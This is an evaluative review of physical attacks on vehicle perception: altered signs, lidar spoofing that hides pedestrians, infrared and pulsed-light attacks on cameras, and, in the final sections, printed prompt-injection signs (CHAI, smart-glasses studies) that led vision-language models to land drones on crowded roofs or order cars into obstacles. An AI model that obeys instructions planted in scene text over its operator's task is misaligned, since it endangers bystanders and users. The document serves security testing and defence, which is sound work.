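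In general, let d be the distance from which the detector finds an unaltered sign, v the car's speed, and t the shortest time in which it can store a sign. The car travels vt in that time, so the number of memory segments is

m = d / vt

Testers usually measure success over fixed intervals, such as every 5 metres, which won't match these segments. If there are n equal intervals, each contains m/n memory segments. A success rate f₁ in the first interval therefore contributes f₁ multiplied by itself m/n times, which is f₁^(m/n), and likewise for the others. Multiplying these contributions gives the system-level rate for a hiding attack:

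SysHA = f₁^(m/n) × f₂^(m/n) × … × fₙ^(m/n)

For an appearing attack, the chance of failure in interval i is 1 − fᵢ, so

SysAA = 1 − (1 − f₁)^(m/n) × (1 − f₂)^(m/n) × … × (1 − fₙ)^(m/n)

With equal rates in each interval, SysAA is never lower than SysHA as long as the approach contains at least one memory segment, because success in every segment includes success in at least one.

A hiding attack can fail because it performs poorly in a single interval. An attack that hides the sign perfectly over half the distance and not at all over the other half has an average success rate of 50 per cent but a SysHA of zero. An appearing attack with the same two rates has a SysAA of 100 per cent.

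### Recalculating the published attacks

Wang and colleagues printed the attacks, measured them outdoors on public detectors over a distance of 30 metres, and applied the formulas. These white-box tests used the detectors the original teams had designed the attacks for. Wang's team didn't know how long a car needs to store a sign, so they averaged SysHA over values of t from 0.05 to 1 second and speeds of 25, 30 and 35 mph.

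| Attack and detector | Lowest rate in any 5-metre interval | Average over all intervals | SysHA |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 on YOLO v2 | 10.0% | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB on YOLO v3 | 56.6% | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE on YOLO v5 | 3.1% | 47.5% | 5.2% |

RP2 hid the sign in nearly every frame from more than 20 metres away but in only 10 per cent of frames between 5 and 10 metres. FTE was least effective between 15 and 20 metres. SIB hid the sign in at least 56 per cent of frames in every distance interval, so its effectiveness dropped much less.

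The team also measured how well the attacks transferred to six detectors that the attackers hadn't used. The average success rate per frame was 39.1 per cent, and the average SysHA was 12.6 per cent.

SIB's designers also proposed an appearing attack. In the white-box test, the hiding attack succeeded in about three times as many frames as the appearing attack. The order reverses when the new formulas are used to estimate success per approach, with 45.1 per cent for hiding and 87.6 per cent for appearing. For transfer attacks, the estimates are 12.4 per cent for hiding and 64.2 per cent for appearing.

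Memory also makes improving an appearing attack less useful. One published design combines a pattern for long distances with another for short distances. In the team's test, it raised the success rate per frame from under 70 to over 80 per cent, but raised SysAA only from 98.2 to 100 per cent. A tester trying to trigger false stop-sign detections could therefore use quite a crude pattern.

A defence has to work throughout the car's approach to stop an appearing attack, but it needs to reveal the sign only once to defeat a hiding attack.

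### What the formulas assume

Like the simulation study, the formulas treat errors as independent, although real errors probably cluster. In the earlier example of five segments at 50 per cent, independence gives a success rate of 3 per cent for hiding attacks and 97 per cent for appearing attacks. If the attack instead worked in every segment on half of the approaches and in none on the other half, both types would succeed 50 per cent of the time.

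The formulas also use the share of successful frames as the probability of success in a whole segment. If a detector misses the sign in every other frame, a car that stores a sign after one detection would store it every time, while a car that requires ten consecutive detections would never store it.

The result also depends heavily on the storage time t. In the memory test, one second was enough, but the researchers didn't try anything shorter. For SIB at 30 mph, the formula gives 70 per cent if the car needs a full second and 3 per cent if it needs a tenth of a second. The published 45.1 per cent is an average over that range, so it doesn't describe any particular car.

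Under SysHA, a late detection also counts as a failed attack. That may be reasonable for a display that only informs the driver, though at 30 mph a driver has less than a second to react if the stop sign first appears on the display when it is 10 metres ahead. The rule is unsuitable for a car that brakes for stop signs by itself, because the car needs about 15 metres to stop from that speed. SIB hid the sign in at least 99 per cent of frames beyond 15 metres, so such a car would nearly always detect it too late.

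Neither formula covers McAfee's attack, in which tape on a sign made one speed limit read as another. The outcome depends on what the car does when two readings of the same sign conflict. The attack has to work from far away if the car keeps the earlier reading, or close to the sign if the later reading replaces it.

### Does memory explain the low success rate?

Wang and colleagues suggest that memory may be a major reason the attacks did so badly on the cars. They note that the 12.6 per cent estimated for public detectors is close to the 6.67 per cent they measured.

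Their own results are hard to reconcile with this explanation. C1 has no memory for stop signs, yet none of the six altered stop signs fooled it. C2 remembers stop signs, yet it is the only car that any attack fooled. Memory may well have protected C3 and C4, but something else protected C1. The simplest explanation is that the attacks didn't transfer to its detector and camera.

The agreement between 12.6 and 6.67 per cent is also weaker than it looks, because the estimate assumes speeds of 25 to 35 mph and the cars drove at 5 mph. A car takes over 13 seconds to cover 30 metres at 5 mph, compared with 2.2 seconds at 30 mph. If the car can store a sign in one second, an attack has to succeed in 95 per cent of each segment's frames at 5 mph to have an even chance of hiding the sign for the whole approach, compared with 73 per cent at 30 mph. By the same formula, an attack with the average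 transfer rates would almost never have worked on the roof.

The two attacks that fooled C2 all three times must therefore have hidden the sign almost completely. Some attacks that failed on the roof may succeed at normal speed, when the camera has fewer chances to detect the sign. The slow test probably made the cars look safer against hiding attacks than they are on the road.

### Limits of the car tests

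The researchers controlled the light carefully, but they tested only in bright sun, so the results may not hold on cloudy days or at night. Testing each car took more than two hours with three runs per sign. The team estimated that 30 runs would take at least ten hours, during which the light would change too much for a fair comparison. They expected more runs to give the same results, because the car already has many chances to detect the sign on each approach. That is plausible for attacks that hardly affect the detector, but an attack that works half the time would fail three times in a row one time in eight.

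The rebuilt attacks are not exact copies either. In the original test conditions, they compare like this:

| Attack | Success rate in the original paper | Success rate of the rebuilt attack |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 63.5% | 60.5% |
| SIB | 60.5% | 84.5% |
| FTE | 98.8% | 98.7% |

The rebuilt SIB is stronger than the published one. In the simulation study, Wang's team used sign images from SIB's designers, which hid the sign from YOLO v3 in only about 10 per cent of images between 15 and 20 metres. The rebuilt version hid it in 99.2 per cent of frames at the same distance. The weather and camera may account for some of that gap. The rebuilt attack succeeded against C2, but the original might not have.

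The results are harder to use because the cars are anonymous. Another laboratory can't repeat the test on C2 without knowing which car it is, owners can't find out whether their car is affected, and buyers can't check whether a later software version still has the weakness.

Wang and colleagues also claim that their results apply to at least 33.2 per cent of the sign recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. They got this figure by adding up the sales of all five candidate brands, including the decoy. Without the decoy, the share would be between 19 and 30 per cent, depending on which brand is the decoy. They also assumed that one model represents everything its maker sold that year.

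The team tried only hiding attacks on the four cars, and their evidence on false signs came from public detectors and the SysAA formula. UC Irvine (2025), where most of the team worked, went further in its announcement, saying that cheap attacks could hide signs from some vehicles and make nonexistent signs appear to others. In the announcement, Wang said that the memory makes spoofing a stop sign "much easier than we expected".

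### False signs on two more cars

*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, by Wang and others, reports a later test of DiffSign, an appearing attack, on two production cars from leading brands, which it doesn't name. The attackers used an image generator to design posters that a detector would read as a road sign but that people would take for a logo or street art. They prepared the posters on YOLO v5, without access to the cars' own models.

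One car couldn't recognise stop signs, so the team used a false 5 km/h speed limit. On the other car, they used a false "Children Crossing" sign. They placed the posters in front of the car or off to the side, and drove past ten times in each arrangement on a sunny afternoon. An observer in the back seat watched the display. The false sign appeared in 97 per cent of the runs.

After each run, the researchers moved the car away from the site and made sure its memory was clear. Otherwise, a sign stored in one run could still be displayed in the next, and the tester would count one success twice. Any acceptance test for a car with sign memory needs the same precaution.

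This result fits the prediction that appearing attacks are easier, but it doesn't prove that memory is the reason. DiffSign was also a stronger attack. In outdoor tests on public detectors, its false speed limit sign succeeded in more than 96 per cent of frames, even at night. At that rate, the cars would probably have displayed the false sign without memory. The false stop sign would test memory better because it succeeded in only 47.8 per cent of frames at night, but the team didn't try it on the cars.

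The images did not always fool people as the attackers intended. In a survey of 121 people, 21 per cent thought that a DiffSign image contained a real sign, and only 41 per cent thought it was likely to appear in daily life. The car test was also limited to what the cars displayed. The researchers warn that a false 5 km/h limit could make a car brake suddenly on a fast road, but they didn't test whether either car would slow down.

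### Manufacturers' responses

Tesla and Mobileye told McAfee they were interested in its findings, but neither announced a plan to fix the cameras already in use. Mobileye said newer versions of its system handled the altered signs. McAfee tested one 2020 vehicle with the latest version and couldn't fool it, but called this testing very limited.

Wang and colleagues informed the makers of all four cars. They report the agreement on anonymity but no repair, and they don't describe retesting C2 afterward, so their paper leaves open whether the two altered stop signs still work against it.

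## Attacks with light and lasers on cameras and lidar

An attack with light leaves no trace once the attacker switches off the source, unlike an altered sign, which can be examined later. Most robotaxis measure distances with lidar, a laser sensor. In lidar spoofing, an attacker sends laser pulses into the sensor to create false measurements. *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues, 2023) compared nine lidar models. In a later study, some of the same researchers hid a pedestrian from the lidar on a car travelling at 60 km/h.

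### How a false pulse adds or removes points

A lidar sends out a short laser pulse and times its echo. The distance to the object is

d = c × t / 2

where c is the speed of light and t is the time until the echo arrives. Light travels about 0.3 metres per nanosecond, so the echo from a car 30 metres away takes 200 nanoseconds. Each pulse gives one point, and a detector then looks for cars and people in the cloud of points.

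According to *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026), an ordinary lidar can't distinguish a real echo from other light that arrives in the same time window. If a false pulse stronger than the real echo arrives 67 nanoseconds after the lidar fires, the lidar records an object 30 metres away as a point at 10 metres. To make a false car appear, an attacker has to place many such points, which requires knowing when the lidar will fire in each direction. A timing error of one nanosecond moves a point by 15 centimetres.

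An attacker can hide an object in two main ways. One is to move the object's points so close to the lidar that the sensor discards them, which again requires precise timing. The other is high-frequency removal (HFR), which sends false pulses faster than the lidar fires, so that a false pulse interferes with every measurement. The object's points then scatter to random distances and its shape disappears. Sato and colleagues call the timed attacks white-box and HFR black-box, referring to knowledge of the lidar's scanning pattern rather than the detector's weights.

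Many newer lidars have features that stop neighbouring lidars from interfering with each other, and these also hinder attackers. Timing randomisation varies when each pulse is sent. Pulse fingerprinting sends pulses in pairs with a varying gap, and the lidar accepts only echoes with the same gap.

### Nine lidar models

Three of the nine lidar models were older, from 2016 and 2017, and six were newer, from 2019 to 2021. Sato and colleagues report how many false points they could add for seven of them. They used timed pulses on the two older lidars in this group and rapid untimed pulses on the five newer ones.

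| Lidar | Protection | False points | Success rate within the affected angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLP-16 | none | 6,523 | 98.5% |
| VLP-32c | none | 9,711 | 82.9% |
| Horizon | timing randomisation | 19,182 | 79.9% |
| Helios 5515 | timing randomisation | 3,203 | 19.4% |
| Realsense L515 | timing randomisation | 321 | 0.1% |
| OS1-32 | timing randomisation | 28 | 43.8% |
| XT32 | fingerprinting | 113 | 2.1% |

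Neither column is enough to rank the sensors. The Horizon had the most false points, but they were scattered at random and an attacker couldn't form them into a chosen shape. The OS1-32 had a fairly high success rate, but the affected angle was only 0.72 degrees wide. Four lidars with timing randomisation had between 28 and 19,182 false points, so a buyer learns little from seeing the feature listed on a data sheet.

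Only the VLP-16 allowed the attackers to draw a chosen shape. The VLP-32c fires two lasers at once, so false points come in pairs at the same distance. Earlier studies of false objects assumed that attackers could draw any shape and tested this almost entirely on the VLP-16.

A realistic car close ahead takes about 2,000 lidar points. Earlier attackers could add only about 200, so they had to find patterns that exploited weaknesses in the detector. An attacker who can add more than 6,000 can reproduce the points a real car would return. The detector is then correct to classify its input as a car, so high robust accuracy offers no protection.

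In these tests, the attacker was 2 to 10 metres from a stationary lidar. Sato and colleagues conclude that daylight hardly weakens a well-focused attack, but they report an outdoor light level of 70 lux, far below normal daylight. Wang and colleagues measured at least 25,000 lux on a sunny car park roof. The 70 lux figure may be a misprint, and a laboratory repeating the test would need to know whether it is.

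### Hiding a pedestrian from a moving car

In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) tested lidar spoofing on a private road. A person drove a car with a lidar on its roof towards a pedestrian standing 2 metres from the lane. The attack equipment stood at the roadside, 10 metres from the pedestrian, and tracked the lidar from up to 110 metres away. The team made four runs at each of six speeds, from 10 to 60 km/h.

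They used HFR against the Horizon. Against the AT128, which has fingerprinting, they used a new version called adaptive HFR. If false pulses arrive at intervals of T and the lidar accepts a gap that is wrong by up to a tolerance τ, the chance of passing the check is ideally

min(1, τ / T)

For example, if the lidar tolerates a timing error of 50 nanoseconds and the attacker sends a false pulse every 500 nanoseconds, one attempt in ten succeeds. Faster pulses succeed more often, but they overheat the laser and weaken it. The adaptive version therefore fires only while the lidar is scanning the object to be hidden. In an indoor test on two fingerprinting lidars, ordinary HFR removed at most about 20 per cent of points, while the adaptive version removed 100 per cent from the AT128 and 96 per cent from the XT32. Widening the attacked angle from 20 to 60 degrees reduced the adaptive version's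 figures to 90 and 38 per cent respectively.

The table shows how often the detector missed the pedestrian. The rates with an attack come from the runs at 60 km/h, and the rates without one are 100 per cent minus the published detection rates.

| Distance to pedestrian | Horizon, no attack | Horizon, HFR | AT128, no attack | AT128, adaptive HFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 24% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
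| 50–60 m | 6% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 11% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 30–40 m | 0% | 100% | 47% | 87% |
| 20–30 m | 0% | 96% | 51% | 50% |
| 10–20 m | 0% | 85% | 50% | 72% |
| 0–10 m | 50% | 85% | 68% | 27% |

The attack on the Horizon clearly worked. For the AT128, the reported 50 per cent success at 20 to 30 metres does not show that the attack had an effect, because the detector missed the pedestrian just as often without an attack. Within 10 metres, it missed him less often under attack, so the two sets of recordings may not be comparable at that range. Sato and colleagues attribute the weaker results near the pedestrian to their equipment, which sometimes failed to pick up the lidar's pulses. That may be true, but the detector's ordinary errors make it impossible to tell from these figures.

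The longer distances still matter for safety. The study's braking distance of 20 metres at 60 km/h excludes reaction time and implies hard braking, at about 7 metres per second squared. At the gentler 3.4 metres per second squared that Wang and colleagues considered safe, the car needs 41 metres to stop, but both attacks hid the pedestrian completely until the car was 40 metres away.

The fast runs measured only whether the detector found the pedestrian. For a system-level test, the team used a vehicle with an older VLP-32c lidar, controlled by the open-source driving system Autoware.ai. Without an attack, it stopped 7 metres before an inflatable car. In HFR tests at up to 5 km/h, it drove into the car. A false wall made it stop from 15 km/h. The paper doesn't give the number of runs, and the team did not test a self-driving vehicle with a newer lidar or at road speed.

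Timing randomisation remains useful against false objects. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026), which describes a lidar attack on a vehicle's estimate of its own position, recommends it as a defence against injected points. Stronger fingerprinting would help against hiding attacks, but longer codes need more laser pulses, and eye safety limits the total power, so a lidar maker can't double the number of pulses at full strength.

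A car could also recognise the attack from the distinctive cloud of random points that HFR leaves, and slow down. An attacker who only wanted to stop the car would still succeed if it braked every time. Recognising the attack also doesn't restore the pedestrian's missing points. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) notes that the remaining cloud is nearly random noise, and proposes recovering the scene from the sensor's full light signal instead.

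### Infrared light on traffic signs

Many camera sensors respond to near-infrared light, which people can't see. In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2026) projected infrared patterns onto traffic signs. The signs look normal to a driver, but the camera records altered colours, mostly in its red channel.

The attackers created the patterns by querying the classifier for its confidence scores and using expectation over transformation, the method behind the 3D-printed turtle. Unlike most earlier infrared attacks, which could only cause an unspecified wrong label, this one could also target a particular label, such as a speed limit instead of a stop sign.

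Zimmer and colleagues report success rates of up to 100 per cent in physical tests, including tests from a vehicle moving at up to 30 km/h. The top figure comes from the best combination of conditions, so it can't serve as an average or a pass mark. They also assume that the camera has no infrared filter and that the car relies on cameras alone. They argue that many car makers leave out the filter because it adds cost and reduces vision in poor light. Their defence, which looks for infrared patterns on signs, reached an F1 score of up to 99 per cent, a measure that combines the share of attacks found with the share of alarms that are correct.

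### Pulsed light and high-dynamic-range cameras

A high-dynamic-range (HDR) camera often takes several exposures in quick succession and merges them. Short exposures preserve detail in bright areas and long ones in dark areas. This works only if the light stays fairly constant. If a lamp flashes every 10 milliseconds, a 50-millisecond exposure receives about five flashes, while a 0.8-millisecond one usually receives none. The merged image can then be too dark, too bright or low in contrast.

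Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Attack*, tested this on seven cameras in a fixed indoor set-up and on a driver-assistance device in a parked car. For the indoor cameras, they compared timed flashes against three controls: no added light, continuous light of the same measured brightness, and flashes at random frequencies. These controls help separate the effect of timing from that of ordinary glare.

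Compared with continuous light, the timed flashes darkened 50.0 per cent of frames from an iPhone 16 Pro and 33.7 per cent of frames from a Wyze security camera by at least 80 per cent. Four of the other five cameras had no frames that darkened that much, and several produced brighter frames. In the fifth, which had no HDR, only 1.0 per cent of frames darkened that much, but 27.0 per cent darkened by at least half, so HDR's merging of exposures can't explain every disturbance.

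Using continuous light as the baseline makes the darkening look more severe than it was. For the Wyze camera, median brightness was 11.2 with no added light, 68.2 under continuous light and 9.0 under the timed flashes. A frame as bright as the undisturbed scene would therefore count as more than 80 per cent darker than the continuous-light control. The camera's behaviour is clearer evidence, because it switched on its spotlight or infrared mode in all ten trials with timed flashes and in none of the twenty control trials.

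The lamp stood 3 metres directly in front of the camera in the parked car. OpenPilot, the driver-assistance software, normally displayed a green path, or a red one when an object was in the way, but it displayed neither during the attack. The area around a traffic cone darkened by at least half in 23 per cent of frames, while a pedestrian and a speed limit sign became brighter. Domeke and colleagues didn't observe the software's internal detections, so the test doesn't show that the car would have hit anything.

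They also tried a defence that discards an exposure if its brightness doesn't fit the others. It found the corrupted exposure in all 756 simulated cases, but the simulation always corrupted the long exposure. An adaptive attacker might disturb several exposures at once, which they didn't test.

### Stripes that change the measured distance

A stereo camera estimates distance by finding the same point in two images taken side by side. The distance is

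Z = f × B / s

where f is the focal length in pixels, B is the gap between the cameras, and s is how far the point shifts from one image to the other. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a gap of 0.3 metres, a car 15 metres away shifts by 20 pixels. If the car carries stripes that repeat every 5 pixels, the software may match a stripe with its neighbour. The shift then becomes 25 pixels, and the car seems to be 12 metres away.

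The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes tests of whether repeating patterns cause distance errors in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. In one test, the researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, which made part of the vehicle seem close enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. The announcement gives no success rates, and the team is due to present the paper in November 2026. Fences and other regular structures can cause the same error without an attacker, so ordinary safety tests should include them too.

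### Parameters for a test with light

A per-pixel limit suits these attacks no better than it suits stickers, so a test protocol has to specify physical conditions instead:

- Power at the sensor. Light from an ordinary lamp spreads out, so four times the distance leaves about a sixteenth of the light. More power doesn't always mean a stronger attack, though. In the HDR tests, the iPhone's brightness changed more at half power than at full power, so testers should try several settings.
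- Range and aiming accuracy. At 100 metres, an aiming error of one degree misses by 1.7 metres. In the lidar test at 60 km/h, a wider beam raised the share of points removed at 20 to 30 metres from 61 to 97 per cent.
- Ambient light. The median brightness change on the iPhone was about 60 units in darkness but only −4.5 at 239 lux, roughly the level of a lit room. A daytime test of the same attack could find almost nothing.
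- Exposure time and frame rate, which determine how many flashes each exposure receives.
- Duration. As with signs, a false object may need only a few frames, while a hiding attack has to last.
- Eye safety. Participants in the lidar road test wore protective goggles if the laser might reach them. A laboratory that reduces power to protect people may be testing a weaker attack than a criminal would use.

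These values belong in the threat model, together with the effort an attacker needs to achieve them.

### Does combining sensors protect a vehicle?

Many vehicles combine cameras, lidar and radar, a method called sensor fusion. The argument for it is that a laser aimed at the lidar leaves the camera working, and a flashing lamp doesn't affect the radar. How much this helps depends on how the vehicle resolves conflicting sensor readings.

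Suppose an attack makes the lidar miss a pedestrian in 96 per cent of frames, while the camera misses him in 10 per cent. If the car brakes when either sensor detects him, and their errors are independent, it misses him in only 9.6 per cent of frames. If it brakes only when both detect him, it misses him in 96.4 per cent. Braking for either sensor therefore protects better against attacks that hide objects, but it is more vulnerable to attacks that add them, because the car will also brake for a false wall that only the lidar detects.

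The errors may not be independent, either. Cameras work poorly at night, when the pulsed-light attack is strongest. Some information comes only from the camera, such as the colour of a traffic light or the number on a speed limit sign, so lidar can't correct errors in it. Domeke and colleagues add that a vehicle may keep using a corrupted video stream if nothing marks it as faulty.

A second sensor of the same kind may not help. In *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026), researchers put a scratched glass cover over one of a stereo camera's two lenses. The camera needs both images to estimate distance, so its estimate was wrong even though the other lens was clean. Training depth models on scratched images didn't stop attackers who redesigned the scratches. Even with several lidars, each area may be visible to only one, because manufacturers avoid overlapping coverage to prevent interference.

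Sato and colleagues call fusion far from sufficient as a defence, and cite their crash with the inflatable car as evidence that driving systems depend heavily on lidar. But the test vehicle detected objects with lidar, and the paper describes no camera or radar to check its readings against, so the crash shows what happens without fusion. *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a review that traces attacks from the sensor to the vehicle's movement, concludes more narrowly that hiding an object from lidar leads to a collision if lidar dominates the fusion, the attack is nearly continuous, and the object is close.

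*SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) reviewed 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception, selected from 124 candidates and published between 2019 and 2025, and identified 20 attack methods. Most of the studies attacked a single type of sensor, and only a few examined fusion. The review also found too little real-world testing and a bias towards short evaluations, so the published success rates are weak evidence of how well the attacks would work on long drives or in changing weather.

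Khan and colleagues argue that attackers can exploit sensor fusion by giving several sensors the same false evidence. They demonstrated this with a combined infrared and lidar attack that creates a phantom object, but only in a digital simulation. On a road, the attacker would have to aim at both sensors of a moving car and make the false objects match in position and time. The simulation can't show how often that would work. Domeke and colleagues also left tests of their attack on a vehicle with lidar or radar to future work.

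## Printed instructions that vision-language models follow

Unlike an attack with light, a printed instruction leaves the sensor's recording intact and works only if the system reads it correctly. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested such signs on drones and cars controlled by a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and answers in text. In one test, a small robot car should have stopped at an obstacle, but with a printed sign on the obstacle, OpenAI's GPT-4o gave the command to drive on in 88 per cent of cases.

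### From false labels to commands

In 2021, Goh and colleagues described typographic attacks on CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with descriptions. CLIP represents images and text in the same mathematical space, so a written word can outweigh what the picture shows. If someone sticks the word "bowl" on a mug, the model may classify the mug as a bowl. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) cites a later benchmark of 99 vision-language models, where misleading text in the scene reduced accuracy by an average of 26 per cent.

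The consequences are more serious when the same model also decides what a machine does. Burbano and colleagues describe such a model as

y = f_l(f_v(I), f_t(p))

where I is the camera image and p is the operator's prompt. The functions f_v and f_t convert both into vectors in a common space, and the language model f_l uses them to produce the answer y, such as "stop". The text on a sign therefore reaches the component that makes the decision. Nothing in the image vectors marks whether a road authority or an attacker put up the sign. Security researchers call this kind of attack prompt injection, because the attacker places an instruction in material that the model was only supposed to interpret.

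### Choosing the words, then the colours

CHAI is a black-box query attack. The attacker can put up a sign, and he knows the task and the operator's prompt. He looks for one sign that produces the answer he wants on as many images of the scene as possible, because he can't know exactly where the camera will be. The search has two stages:

1. A second language model proposes short phrases. The attacker adds each phrase to the images in high-contrast colours, queries the target, and reports the results back so that the next proposal can be better. This produces a list, which the researchers limited to ten entries.
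2. An optimiser tries random combinations of phrase, letter colour and background colour, keeps the most successful ones, and samples more often from similar combinations.

UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026) lists size and position among the features its method can optimise. In the published experiments, the team varied only the wording and colours, to save queries.

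Wording had a larger effect than colour. In the drone-landing task, poorly chosen words in optimised colours fooled GPT-4o in 6 per cent of cases, while well-chosen words in plain colours fooled it in 26 per cent. Optimising both raised the rate to 73 per cent. A tester who printed every phrase in black and white would therefore have missed most of the successful attacks. According to UC Santa Cruz, the researchers don't fully understand why appearance matters so much.

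### Drones, driving decisions and a robot car

The team tested GPT-4o and InternVL2.5 8B, a small model with public weights, on three tasks. In the landing task, the model chose between an empty roof and a crowded one. In the driving task, the model answered a series of questions about six camera views from a system called DriveLM, then chose an action. In the tracking task, the model judged whether a car was the police car that a drone system called CloudTrack was meant to find. The attacker had added writing to an ordinary car. An attack succeeded if the model gave the answer the attacker wanted, and the table shows how often that happened.

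| Task and model | Design images, no attack | Design images, CHAI | New images, no attack | New images, CHAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing, GPT-4o | 0.0% | 72.8% | 0.0% | 71.4% |
| Landing, InternVL | 15.5% | 66.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Driving, GPT-4o | 6.2% | 81.8% | 2.1% | 81.9% |
| Driving, InternVL | 29.4% | 54.7% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Tracking, GPT-4o | 0.0% | 92.0% | 0.0% | 91.0% |
| Tracking, InternVL | 14.5% | 92.5% | 15.0% | 66.5% |

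On new driving images, InternVL gave the attacker's answer a third of the time with no sign present, so the sign added only 18 percentage points. GPT-4o made fewer errors without an attack but was more vulnerable to the signs on these images. Burbano and colleagues attribute this vulnerability to GPT-4o's better text recognition.

The success rates UC Santa Cruz reported, 68.1 per cent for landing and 95.5 per cent for tracking, come from an earlier version of *CHAI* (2025). The revised version lowers the tracking result and raises the landing result. The comparison with SceneTAP, an earlier attack that designs a separate text for each image, changed much more. SceneTAP's success rate against InternVL in the tracking task fell from 82.5 per cent to 42.5 per cent, so CHAI's lead grew from 10 points to 50.

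The samples are small. The researchers mention over 100 images across all three tasks. If they split about 100 images evenly between the tasks, and between design images and new ones, each rate would be based on about 17 images. They ran the attacks several times because a model can give different answers to the same image, but repeated queries don't add new scenes.

Testing on new scenes matters because a sign can be tuned too closely to one view. Optimising a separate landing sign for each image raised the success rate against GPT-4o to 84 per cent on those images but lowered it to 48 per cent on new ones.

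In a closed-loop simulation of the landing task, the team put a sign on the more dangerous of two roofs. The drone always chose the safer roof when there was no sign, but landed on the more dangerous one in 92 per cent of runs with the sign. The attack can therefore keep working as the camera moves. However, every run used the same flight path and the same two roofs, and the paper doesn't give the number of runs, so 92 per cent isn't a general rate for drone landings.

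For the robot car, the researchers printed the signs and placed them on or beside a second robot car blocking the way. They varied the lighting and the positions of the car and the sign.

| Model | No sign | Sign on the obstacle | Sign beside the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.3% | 87.8% | 92.5% |
| InternVL | 17.4% | 54.3% | 42.1% |

The paper defines success as a command that makes the car drive into the obstacle, but it describes evaluating photographs taken from the car, so the percentages probably count wrong commands rather than collisions.

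In one example, GPT-4o described the obstacle and warned that driving forward could cause a collision, but then cited the sign as a reason to proceed. Because it had identified the obstacle, it would have passed a test of obstacle detection.

### Smart glasses and newer models

GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the CHAI results may not describe later models. In *Devil in the Lens*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on more than 200 photographs taken indoors with Meta smart glasses, each of which included printed text. The attackers knew the type of scene but not the user's question or the model's weights.

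The table covers three of their six tasks. The text was meant to make the model give a fixed reply instead of analysing the scene in the first task, give the wrong direction to an exit in the second, and describe a path with stairs as safe in the third. Another language model, GPT-5.2, judged whether each attack succeeded. Where a cell has two figures, the second is the rate with a defence that blurs suspicious text.

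| Model | Fixed reply | Wrong exit | Stairs ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 100%, then 15% | 100%, then 12% | 100%, then 15% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100%, then 4% | 23%, then 0% | 88%, then 8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4%, then 0% | 54%, then 8% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 35%, then 4% | 0% | 62%, then 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 31%, then 12% | 0% | 62%, then 23% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15%, then 0% | 0% | 23%, then 4% |

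The newer Gemini 3 Flash resisted two attacks that nearly always worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, but it gave the wrong exit direction more than twice as often. A model update therefore calls for a new test, as a change of camera does. In *Reading Between the Pixels*, Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026) also found that vulnerability varied between models, and concluded that no single defence would suit them all.

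Nearly all the published success rates are multiples of 1/26, which suggests that each table cell represents 26 photographs. That is too few for a rate of zero to prove that a model is immune. The abstract gives 60 per cent as the highest real-world success rate, although the rate for one model was 100 per cent on three tasks. The 60 per cent figure may be an average over tasks.

Distance had the strongest effect. The rate for Qwen3-VL-235B fell from 67 per cent at 1 metre to 29 per cent at 2.5 metres, and GPT-4o's fell from 26 per cent to zero. These distances apply only to the prints tested, since larger prints would be legible from farther away. Dim light and a 45-degree angle usually made less difference.

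The study also supports the claim that one wording can work on several models, since all 12 received the same photographs. The CHAI team ran its search separately for GPT-4o and InternVL, so its results show transfer between images rather than between models. The team also gave examples of successful driving attacks in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English, but no success rates. Li and colleagues used Chinese and German, as well as fluorescent ink visible only under ultraviolet light. A bystander may therefore be unable to read text that the model follows.

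### Which signs should a machine obey?

A model that ignored all text in the scene would resist these attacks, but it would also ignore roadworks signs. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (Chang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sign directing a car to the right. Obeying the same words is correct if there is a roadblock ahead, but disastrous if the road to the right leads off a cliff.

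The team tested seven models with helpful and misleading texts. A model counted as following a text if its plan moved closer to the text's goal than to the user's instruction. The figures below seem to come from an image-editing task, where a helpful text might be a notice forbidding changes to a picture. Most models were more vulnerable in the team's household-robot task.

| Model | Misleading text followed | Helpful text followed | Misleading, with defence | Helpful, with defence |
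|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.0% | 65.0% | 0.7% | 99.0% |
| GPT-5 | 0.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 97.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.5% | 45.3% | 0.7% | 100.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.5% | 9.3% | 3.3% | 98.0% |
| DeepSeek-VL 7B | 0.0% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 38.0% |

GPT-5 and DeepSeek-VL resisted every attack, so a test with only attacks would have ranked them joint first. They also ignored nearly all the helpful texts, so they may have resisted the attacks because they hardly used text in the image. An acceptance test needs separate limits for misleading and helpful text, because in a single average, good results on one could offset failures on the other.

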